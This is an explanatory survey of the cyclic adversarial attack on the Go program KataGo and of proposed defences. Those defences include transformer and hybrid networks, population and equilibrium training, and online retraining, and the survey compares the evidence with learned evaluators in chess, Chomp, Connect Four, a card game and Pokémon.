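KataGo has changed a good deal since these tests. In May 2024 the project began releasing stronger networks of a larger design. Tseng's team didn't attack those because they would have had to adapt their software first. On 22 March 2026 KataGo's training site announced another strong network of the larger design, which an outside contributor had trained with a new method of adjusting the weights. On 8 April the site added an even larger network, which the project then began using for self-play.

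The March network trained mostly on KataGo's public self-play data, in which some games start from positions with rings, so it has probably learned the existing defences. Nobody appears to have published a test of either 2026 network against the old adversaries, or against a new one trained to beat it, so their resistance to the cyclic attack is unknown. The old adversaries would probably do badly, as they did against the May 2024 network, but that network seemed safe until researchers trained an adversary against it for another 293 GPU-days.

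New versions of the KataGo software don't show whether retraining removes the weakness either, because the software mainly runs the search, and the judgement of rings comes from whichever network the user loads. KaTrain, a program for playing and analysing Go, switched to KataGo 1.18.1 in August 2026, but an updated copy that still uses a network from 2022 has the original weakness.

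## Would another architecture or another way of training remove it?

A different architecture may reduce the cyclic weakness, but a transformer network that learned Go by self-play still had it. Researchers have also suggested training against populations of opponents, using methods that aim for an equilibrium, and letting programs keep learning while in use. Nobody appears to have tested any of these against the cyclic attack.

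### Why convolution came under suspicion

The established Go programs that lose to the cyclic attack use convolutional networks, although FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source and only probably do. Each convolutional layer typically carries information only one point further, so it takes 18 layers to cross a 19-line board. KataGo's global pooling carries information across the board faster but can't connect one particular stone with another. If David Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis is right, this local processing makes a ring of stones look safer than it is.

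A transformer relates distant points directly, through an operation called attention. Let *x<sub>j</sub>* be the list of numbers that describes point *j*. The new description of point *i* is

$$y_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,V x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where *V* is a table of weights, *q<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>j</sub>* are lists of *d* numbers that the network computes from the two points, and *j* and *m* run over the whole board. The share *a<sub>ij</sub>* is large when *q<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>j</sub>* match well, however far apart the points are. A stone on one side of a ring can therefore get information from the opposite side in a single layer.

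This doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, because two distant stones belong to the same group only if an unbroken chain connects them, and the network still has to work out those connections. Earlier research on image recognition was also inconclusive. Tseng and colleagues cite several studies that found transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks to manipulated images, and several others that dispute this.

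### A transformer that learned only from its own games

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images. They otherwise followed a training recipe similar to KataGo's, starting from random weights and using only the network's own self-play games. Earlier transformers for Go had trained on games played by people or convolutional programs, and might have copied errors from those games.

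The transformer's strongest version took 563 GPU-days to train and had 16 layers. That is slightly more than KataGo's 19-day run used in 2019, but 1.4% of the estimate for KataGo's May 2024 network. The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same computing power per move. *Vision transformer*, a page on the attack project's website, estimates its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, comparable to the strongest professionals. On the Go server KGS, it ranked among the top players and beat several KataGo bots.

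The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. In the four wins and four losses shown on the website, it won by 86.5 to 130.5 points and lost by 261.5 to 337.5. These margins are typical of a very weak player that sometimes captures an enormous group.

The researchers then trained the adversary against the transformer for about 409 more GPU-days, after which the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. This extra training used 73% as much computing power as the transformer's own training. That share is much larger than in the attacks on KataGo, mainly because the transformer had so little training.

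One of the new adversary's wins also shows that capturing the inner group isn't always enough. The adversary had finished its inner group in the centre by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it on move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the inner group, which is the usual defence. But the adversary built a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring could no longer avoid capture, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

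Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. He gave his surrounding groups many liberties, so the transformer would have to recognise the danger early to save its ring. He began to fill the ring's liberties around move 176, and the ring was lost after move 208.

The transformer even misjudged rings on 11-by-11 boards, where ten convolutional layers are enough to carry information from one edge to the other. The error can therefore occur even when the stones aren't far apart.

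The experiment shows that a network can have the cyclic weakness without convolution. Convolution could still be one of several causes, since a transformer might reach the same wrong judgement in another way. Convolution might also make the weakness worse. The transformer's results aren't directly comparable with KataGo's because the two networks differ in strength and training. A fairer test would train a convolutional network for the same 563 GPU-days and attack it in the same way.

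Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other architecture, would solve the problem. The experiment's 16 layers and 563 GPU-days are too little to exclude this. Convolutional networks kept the weakness through far longer training, which is a reason for doubt, but a transformer might benefit more from the extra games. *Beyond the Board*, an article by FAR.AI, the institute behind the experiment, suggests the cause may lie in self-play or in the strategic nature of Go.

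### Three games against professionals

The team paid two professionals to play the transformer, which used 65,536 visits per move. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, lost by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan, won his first game and lost the second.

Early in the first game, Li started Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. The transformer made several small errors and then a larger one on move 34, where it should have captured a single stone. Moves 36 and 38 were also mistakes, and by move 61 Li was well ahead. The transformer later tried to build a living group inside his territory at the top of the board, but the group died, and Li won after 209 moves.

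Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch. On move 11, the transformer gave him a chance to start it, but he didn't take it. The game was mostly close, with Li often slightly ahead, and the transformer won by four points. Its weights were frozen, so Li might have gained the same advantage again if he had been free to play the opening.

Early KataGo networks had the same weakness until Wu added the Flying Dagger opening to their training. Missing examples therefore seem to matter more here than the architecture, although the evidence from the transformer is a single game. People also find this opening difficult, so the weakness is less surprising than the misjudged rings.

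### Mixing the two kinds of layer

A network can also combine convolution and attention. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such network, ResTNet. It consists of residual blocks, each with two convolutional layers, and transformer blocks, which treat every point of the board as a separate unit.

The order of the blocks made a large difference. The researchers trained 11 arrangements of six blocks by self-play on a 9-by-9 board and tested them against four KataGo networks. The best one repeated two residual blocks followed by a transformer block and won 60.8% of its games. Residual blocks alone won 54.6%, and transformer blocks alone won 39.9%. An arrangement that began with a transformer block and then used mostly residual blocks won 43.9%. The researchers conclude that a network should first pick out local patterns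 and then relate them across the board.

They then compared a hybrid of seven residual and three transformer blocks with a network of ten residual blocks on the full-size board. To save computing power, they trained both on a million games between strong amateurs instead of through self-play.

| Test | Residual blocks only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
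| Games lost to the cyclic adversary from ring positions | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Mean squared error about who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

For the second row, the researchers took 24 positions with a ring from Wang and colleagues' published games and had each network play 30 games from each. The hybrid lost less often than the other network from all 24 positions, but it still lost at least 40% of its games from seven of them.

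In the third row, the networks predicted the final owner of the ring's stones, from +1 for Black to −1 for White. A confident wrong answer gives a squared error of 4, and always answering 0, meaning undecided, gives an error of 1. On average, the hybrid did no better than always answering 0, but its error varied widely and was below 1 in 13 of the 24 games. The network without transformer blocks had an error below 1 in only four games and was often confidently wrong.

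The ladder test suggests that the improvement isn't specific to rings. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a stone could escape from a ladder. Half of the stones could, so guessing would be right about half the time. The hybrid had evidently learned more about long-range patterns than the other network had from the same games.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same article, reports that the hybrid won 56.7% of its games against the other network. (Neither Wu is KataGo's developer.) The hybrid's gain against the adversary was therefore much larger than its modest gain in strength, which suggests that being a slightly better player doesn't alone explain why it lost less often.

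These results are the best evidence that architecture matters, but they don't show that the hybrid is robust, because the adversary was trained against KataGo, not the hybrid. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against that adversary, then lost to new ones trained against them. The earlier version acknowledges that the hybrid might fail against other kinds of attack, and the published article leaves new adversarial strategies to future work. Ju and colleagues expect that self-play would make the hybrid even harder to attack. But the transformer Tseng's team tested was trained by self-play and still lost most of its games to a newly trained adversary.

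The network without transformer blocks learned only from human games, yet it misjudged rings badly. Neither self-play nor convolution is therefore necessary for the error. Large, vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a lack of examples could explain the error in both cases. Self-play may then preserve the error because neither side has learned to exploit it.

### KataGo's own transformers

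KataGo introduced transformer networks in 2026, and the analysis service AI Sensei soon switched to the strongest of them. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the company says that its analysis became significantly stronger at essentially the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. It gives no figures and has a commercial interest in the claim. If the claim is right, these networks use computing power much better than the transformer of 2024, which was weaker than convolutional networks given the same computing power.

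Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against the cyclic attack. AI Sensei's claim about complicated fights concerns ordinary analysis, in which dangerous rings almost never occur. If the new networks were trained on KataGo's usual self-play data, their training included ring positions, so even a good result against an adversary wouldn't show how much the architecture contributed. Researchers would have to train both kinds of network on the same games, without the added rings, to find that out.

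### Training against a population

Population methods train a program against a collection of different opponents, including some whose purpose is to find its weaknesses.

Lanctot and colleagues proposed one such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in 2017. It starts with a few strategies and plays them against one another to fill a table of results. It then calculates an equilibrium for that table, which assigns each strategy a probability. It trains a new strategy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn with those probabilities, adds it to the collection, and repeats.

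Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. If the collection contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once it contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. Once it contains all three, the equilibrium is to play each with probability one third, and no new strategy can beat that on average.

In Go, an adversary trained to find the cyclic attack could be added to the collection of strategies, and the next strategy would then have to defend against it. But an equilibrium over that collection covers only the strategies already in it, so it doesn't protect against an attack that training has failed to find. Choosing between several networks at random wouldn't help much either if they all misjudge rings of stones.

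AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related method called a league. Its main players trained against current and past members of the league, and faced difficult opponents more often. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the league as a whole. The league kept frozen copies of its members so that main players wouldn't forget old defences. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the highest rank on the game's public server. That is evidence of its strength against people, but doesn't show how well it would do against a newly trained adversary.

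The nine rounds of attack and defence by Tseng and colleagues resembled a small league, but each adversary started from the previous one, and all of them attacked rings. A league could restart some of its exploiters from an early stage, which might produce more variety, since the team found the gift attack that way.

Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested population training in two simulated environments by training new adversaries against the resulting players. Adversaries needed more training to beat a player that had faced a population of opponents, and larger populations gave more protection. This is the most relevant evidence for the approach, but the environments were much simpler than Go, and the players could still be exploited.

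The main obstacle in Go is the amount of computing. Training the adversaries in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, or about 570 each. At that rate, a hundred adversaries would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,511 estimated for KataGo's May 2024 network. A league of a hundred players would also have 4,950 possible pairings, although it wouldn't need to play all of them often.

Tseng and colleagues suggest reducing the computing required by using latent adversarial training. This method makes small changes to the numbers inside the network until it gives a wrong answer, then trains it to resist them. Each attack takes far less computing than finding a complete game that deceives the network, but the altered numbers may not correspond to any real position. To work, the training would have to make the network better at judging rings in real positions, which remains untested.

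### Methods that aim for an equilibrium

Other methods try to reach an equilibrium without a separate population. Perolat and colleagues (2022) used one to train DeepNash for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. Tseng and colleagues mention this method because it can handle very large games. Stratego's game tree is about 10<sup>175</sup> times as large as Go's.

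In simple self-play, two players can chase each other in circles, as they would by switching from rock to paper to scissors. DeepNash's training dampens this by keeping each player close to a reference strategy. In simplified form, the reward for a move *a* becomes

$$r'(a)=r(a)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

where *r(a)* is the ordinary reward, *π(a)* is the probability that the current strategy gives the move, and *ρ(a)* is the probability under the reference strategy. The constant *η* sets the strength of the penalty. If *η* is 0.2 and a player raises a move's probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the penalty is about 0.22. A matching term for the opponent keeps the game zero-sum. When the players settle down, their strategy becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

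These steps lead to an equilibrium in theory, but DeepNash approximates them with a neural network and a limited number of games, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Although DeepNash became one of the highest-ranked players on an online Stratego platform, nobody can calculate its exploitability in the full game.

The method also addresses a different problem from the one that seems to affect KataGo. In Stratego, a player has to choose unpredictably, because an opponent who can guess where the pieces are will take advantage. Go has no hidden information, so perfect play doesn't require randomness. KataGo's problem is that neither side in self-play discovers how to capture a large ring. DeepNash's penalty discourages abrupt changes of strategy, but it doesn't direct training towards long plans that look bad at first. The method might still find such plans, because it can preserve some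 variety in the players' moves, but only an experiment in Go could show whether it does.

Programs using counterfactual regret minimisation, another equilibrium method, have beaten professional poker players. The method records how much better each alternative decision would have been and chooses the better ones more often in later rounds. Its basic form has to cover decisions throughout the game, and Go has too many for that. A version with a neural network could cover far more positions, but it would again depend on the network's evaluation of positions that were rare in its training.

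### Programs that learn during deployment

In the attacks on KataGo, the network never adapted to the adversary training against it. One adversary trained against a series of newer KataGo networks as they appeared, but those updates weren't a response to its attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that changes the program while people are trying to exploit it. A Go server could collect the games its program loses, look for mistakes and retrain the network on them, so that the attacker would have to find a new weakness.

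A known attack wouldn't take long to stop. In the first of the nine rounds, the victim's win rate against the adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days, or half a day on 28 GPUs of the same type. The server could respond between matches, though not during a game. But people can change their attack quickly too, as Pelrine did when he copied the large-ring attack.

A server might instead try to detect the attacker. For image classifiers, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2020) developed a defence that stores past queries and flags users who send many similar ones. A server could easily notice an adversary that needs a million training games, but not a person who has already learned the attack, because they could win their first game.

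Neither defence works well for a program that anyone can download. An attacker can practise against a private copy, where the server can't monitor the games or change the network, and play on the server only once the attack works. Keeping the network secret makes this harder, but it didn't protect FineArt or Golaxy.

If a program learns from its opponents, someone could also lose games on purpose to teach it that a bad move works. The server would have to check what the program learns, for example by playing out the disputed positions, and test each new network against both old attacks and ordinary opponents. KataGo's public training already does this slowly, with Wu choosing the positions, but new adversaries have still beaten KataGo.

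## Do learned evaluators in other games have similar weaknesses?

Learned evaluators also misjudge positions in chess, Chomp, Connect Four and Pokémon, but there is little evidence outside Go that an opponent can exploit a particular error repeatedly. A wrong evaluation does no harm if search corrects it before the program moves. An error that search misses is a blind spot only if an opponent can steer games towards it and a much weaker player would avoid it. Four recent studies each test only some of these conditions.

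### Errors that a short search repairs

The chess program Leela Chess Zero learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and uses a transformer network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined a 15-layer version to see which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. They removed the later layers' contributions and passed the intermediate result through the policy network's normal output. The chosen moves get better in later layers. In a tournament without search, the policy after the second-to-last layer rated 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

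The full Leela network solved 88.6% of 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess without search. In some of the puzzles it failed, an earlier layer had found the solution but a later layer replaced it with another move. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. There were about 450 of them (4.5% of the total and 40% of the failures), an estimate based on the number that a later experiment recovered. Several other Leela networks also lose correct solutions in later layers.

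The team filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for difficult ones with a forced line of at least three moves. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network's top choice was a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate.

To check whether the earlier layers had found these moves by luck, the researchers cut a connection inside the network that carries information from the square where the solution's third move lands to the square where its first move lands. They used puzzles where the network showed signs of looking ahead and the second-to-last layer preferred the right move. Cutting the connection removed that preference in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut the 4,095 others in the same part of the network. So in at least some puzzles,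 the network had worked out the continuation before it discarded the move.

The likely cause is a preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. When the team changed the activations just before the last layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Sacrifices are much more common in puzzles than in ordinary games, so the same change could well make Leela weaker in ordinary games.

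A little search corrects nearly all of these errors. Leela measures its search in nodes, which are roughly equivalent to visits. The table shows how often it played the right first move in the forgotten puzzles.

| Nodes | Right first move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 800 | 97.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

At the speed AlphaZero reached in chess, searching 2,048 nodes would take about a fortieth of a second. Search works this quickly because the policy network still gives the right move a typical probability of 16%, so the search soon tries it. After that move, the value network's average estimate of Leela's winning chance rises from 21.6% to 75.6%. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's value network often keeps predicting a win for KataGo until just before the capture, so the search has to look much further ahead.

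Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in self-play on the forgotten puzzles. It gave the right move the most visits in 99.4% of them, so if such positions had come up in training, the policy network would have been trained toward the right move. This may not hold for rings in Go. In the ten ring positions described earlier, which were harder than average, KataGo favored a losing move even with more visits than it used in self-play, so self-play search can also train the network toward the wrong move.

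The chess study didn't train an opponent against Leela. Its puzzles mostly involve Leela missing a winning attack of its own. That weakness would be hard to exploit, because the opponent would have to allow the attack and rely on Leela missing it, and at 2,048 nodes Leela missed fewer than one in a hundred.

Search also repairs errors in Pokémon, but less reliably. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for the official doubles format, in which each player has two Pokémon on the field and both players choose moves simultaneously. Chance affects the result of each turn, and some details of the opponent's team are hidden. The program trains by self-play and searches with counterfactual regret minimisation, the equilibrium method used in poker. It uses a value network to evaluate positions where the search stops.

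Yu tested the value network on pairs of positions that differ in a single fact, such as which Pokémon is faster. One position in each pair was a proven win and the other a proven loss. To make sure no network had influenced the proof, Yu scored every unfinished line as a loss, a draw and a win in turn, and checked that the result stayed the same.

On a scale from −1 to +1, correct estimates for a win and a loss would differ by about 2. For nearly all the networks trained before mid-August 2026, the average difference was between 0.05 and 0.14, and none of them separated more than 3 of 123 pairs by 0.7 or more. Later networks averaged about 0.2, a tenth of the correct difference.

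With search, the same networks chose the right move in at least 11 of 14 hand-built positions. Yu also tested them on 33 late endgames in which a proof limits the possible value. The search gave values within those limits for every network, although 79% of the worst network's direct estimates were outside them. In a late endgame, the search can follow many lines to the end of the battle, so the network's errors matter less.

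Early in a battle, the search depends heavily on the network, which is too optimistic about its own side. One early version overestimated the results of positions in the first two turns by 0.28 on average. Neither further training nor deeper search removed this optimism. In matches against people, the mean squared error of the program's predicted winning chances, after search, was 0.22 on the first three turns, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. From the eighth turn on, it was 0.10. Part of the early error is unavoidable because chance decides so much of what follows.

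Yu also reset one network's value output and retrained it only on actual game results. The new version played about equally well, but it still rated proven losses at +0.22 on average. Yu attributes this to self-play covering too few of the relevant positions, which is also a likely reason for KataGo's trouble with rings.

### Errors that self-play leaves in place

Chomp and Connect Four have exact solutions, so researchers can check every move a program makes. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games and compared their moves with those of perfect solvers.

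Chomp starts with a rectangular grid of squares, of which the top left one is poisoned. A player chooses a square and removes it together with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses. The solver gives each position *s* a Grundy number,

$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{g(s') : s' \text{ is one move after } s\}$$

where mex is the smallest non-negative whole number missing from the set. A position has the number 0 exactly when the player to move will lose against perfect play, so a winning move is one that leaves the opponent on 0.

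The poisoned square alone has the number 0. A line of two squares has one safe move, which leads to 0, so its number is 1. An L of three squares has two safe moves, both leading to a line of two, so its number is 0. The first player therefore wins on a 2-by-2 board by taking the corner opposite the poison, which leaves the L.

The same idea works on any square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's row moves in the column and each column move in the row. In the recorded games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the ordinary AlphaZero-style program found a correct move whenever it could win. The plan doesn't work on 9-by-10 and 10-by-11 boards, where the program did much worse. The table gives the results of 60 games for each version. A flawless game is one in which the solver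 found no mistakes by either side.

| Game | Correct moves, ordinary training | Correct moves, extra signal | Flawless games, ordinary training | Flawless games, extra signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 | 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 | 60 |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 | 0 |

The first player can always win Chomp with perfect play. On both longer boards, the ordinary program lost that advantage with its first move in every game. Its mistakes in Connect Four may be less serious than they appear in the table, because the solver also ranks faster wins higher, and some of the moves that didn't match the solver's may still have won, but more slowly.

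The reward problem is that the final result doesn't show which move was the mistake, and in these games only a few moves may keep a win. If the network misjudges them, tree search can select a wrong move, which the next network learns to imitate. Kong and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of the errors. They also tried giving the network several recent positions in Chomp, but its share of correct moves was lower on both boards.

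Their other remedy adds a term to the loss used in training:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{policy}} + \ell_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{aux}} = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)$$

Here *p(a)* is the probability that the policy network gives to move *a*, and *q* divides almost all of its probability equally among the moves the solver considers best. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the new term. The search method and the way the program plays its training games stay the same. The large improvement in Chomp therefore suggests that the network could learn much better play but hadn't received a good enough training signal.

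The improved program still made mistakes outside its usual games. On the 10-by-11 board, it played 60 flawless games against itself but found a best move in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. An opponent who left the usual lines might reach such positions. The sample is small, but it shows why a perfect record in self-play doesn't prove that a program is sound. KataGo's developers also couldn't copy the method directly, because nobody has a perfect solver for the full Go board.

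The search used in the experiment didn't correct these errors, and the study doesn't show whether more search would have. An opponent with the solver could beat the ordinary program every time on the longer boards, but that is true of any program that loses the advantage at the start. People also find it hard to choose the right first square on such boards. Nobody in the study tried to find a mistake that a weak player could provoke repeatedly, so the study is evidence of wrong evaluations but not of a blind spot.

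### Opponents trained to win

Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players draw from shuffled 30-card decks and hide their hands. ByteRL, which won the 2022 competition, chooses its moves with a neural network and no search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) describes a rival that combines search with networks trained to imitate the runner-up. The search guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times and chooses the turn with the best average value across the guesses.

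The rival won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL under the official time limit. Without search, it won only 26.8%. In theory, the search can go wrong because it evaluates each guess at the hidden cards as if all the cards were visible. Rubin therefore tested whether the search made the agent easier to exploit.

The attacker was another program that trained against one frozen agent at a time, on a fixed set of 32 decks. It eventually won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL, close to the 90.4% reported by the researchers who devised the attack. It won 61.9% against a search agent that made 16 guesses about the hidden cards and 69.3% against one that made 64. The attacker's win rate was 28 points lower against the 16-guess agent than against ByteRL, although Rubin describes those two agents as closely matched in games against each other.

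The version under attack differed from the one that won 50.5% against ByteRL. It made 16 guesses instead of 64 and, unlike the other version, knew the opponent's deck. In a separate test, knowing the deck raised the search agent's win rate against ByteRL to 59.6%, so this knowledge may explain part of the attacked version's resistance. Rubin also gives only one result per defence, apparently from a single training run of the attacker. The difference between 61.9% and 69.3% could therefore be chance, and the experiment can't show whether more guesses make an agent easier or harder to exploit. Rubin didn't attack the version that played the official games, which used far more search.

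A difference of 28 points is still large, and it supports Timbers and colleagues' finding, from two versions of AlphaZero, that match results between programs are a poor guide to how exploitable they are. The attack on ByteRL also works repeatedly. But the study reports win rates without identifying a recurring mistake, and an attack can succeed without one. In games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player can lose heavily even if all its evaluations are correct.

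The Pokémon study measured how much predictability can weaken a program. At each turn, Yu's attacker was given the probability of each move the program might choose, but not the move it drew. When the program always played its most probable move, the attacker won 77.7% of 256 games. When the program drew its moves at random from those probabilities, the attacker won 49.6%. Both tests used the same value network, so predictability alone accounts for the difference of 28 percentage points, which is as large as the one between the card agents.

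This kind of weakness did not show up in match results either. Yu replaced the program's equilibrium search with a simpler method that chooses each player's moves separately. The two versions were about equal in 2,048 games against each other, but the attacker won 83.6% of its games against the simpler version when that version drew its moves at random.

The attacker's 49.6% doesn't show that the Pokémon program is free of blind spots. The attacker chose its replies from tables the program had calculated with its own value network, so the attacker would share any misjudgement in that network. A test equivalent to victim-play would need an attacker that trains on the results of whole battles.

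People haven't clearly found a repeatable way to beat the program either. In best-of-three matches on a public server, it won 53.4% of first games, 50.5% of second games and 61.8% of third games, so its opponents didn't do better as a match went on. But three games give an opponent little chance to discover a weakness. In private matches, the most frequent opponent played it 72 times, and the program's wins fell from 27 in the first half of those games to 21 in the second. Against the second most frequent opponent, who played 34 games, its wins rose from 10 to 12. Both changes could be chance.

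### Comparison with the cyclic attack

The table compares the evidence from each game. The cyclic attack is the only case in which the program makes a serious misjudgement, fails to correct it even with a great deal of search, and faces opponents who can provoke it repeatedly.

| Program | Wrong evaluation | Effect of search | Repeated exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo (Go) | rings of stones | adversary still wins 72% at ten million visits | yes, by programs and people |
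| Leela Chess Zero | mostly winning sacrifices | 99.1% of errors repaired at 2,048 nodes | not tested |
| AlphaZero-style programs (Chomp, Connect Four) | many wrong moves by exact standards | errors remain at the one setting tested | not tested |
| ByteRL (card game) | not tested | plays without search | attacker wins 90%, but no specific error identified |
| Rubin's search agents (card game) | not tested | attacker wins less often than against ByteRL | attacker wins 62% to 69%, one result each |
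| PokaiTrainer (Pokémon) | wins and losses barely separated | repairs many late errors, but early optimism remains | none found, with an attacker that shares the value network |

Wrong evaluations therefore seem to be common in learned programs, but there is little evidence outside Go that opponents can exploit them repeatedly. Of these four studies, only the one on the card game trained an opponent on complete games, and its clearest success was against a program that doesn't search. The exploits people found against OpenAI Five suggest that Go is not unique.

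The lack of results for chess and Pokémon doesn't show that those programs are safer than KataGo, since ordinary play hadn't revealed the cyclic attack on KataGo. The most useful test in chess would be to train an adversary against a frozen copy of Leela that searches several thousand nodes per move. The adversary would have to find errors that persist through much more search than those on the forgotten puzzles, nearly all of which Leela corrects within 2,048 nodes.
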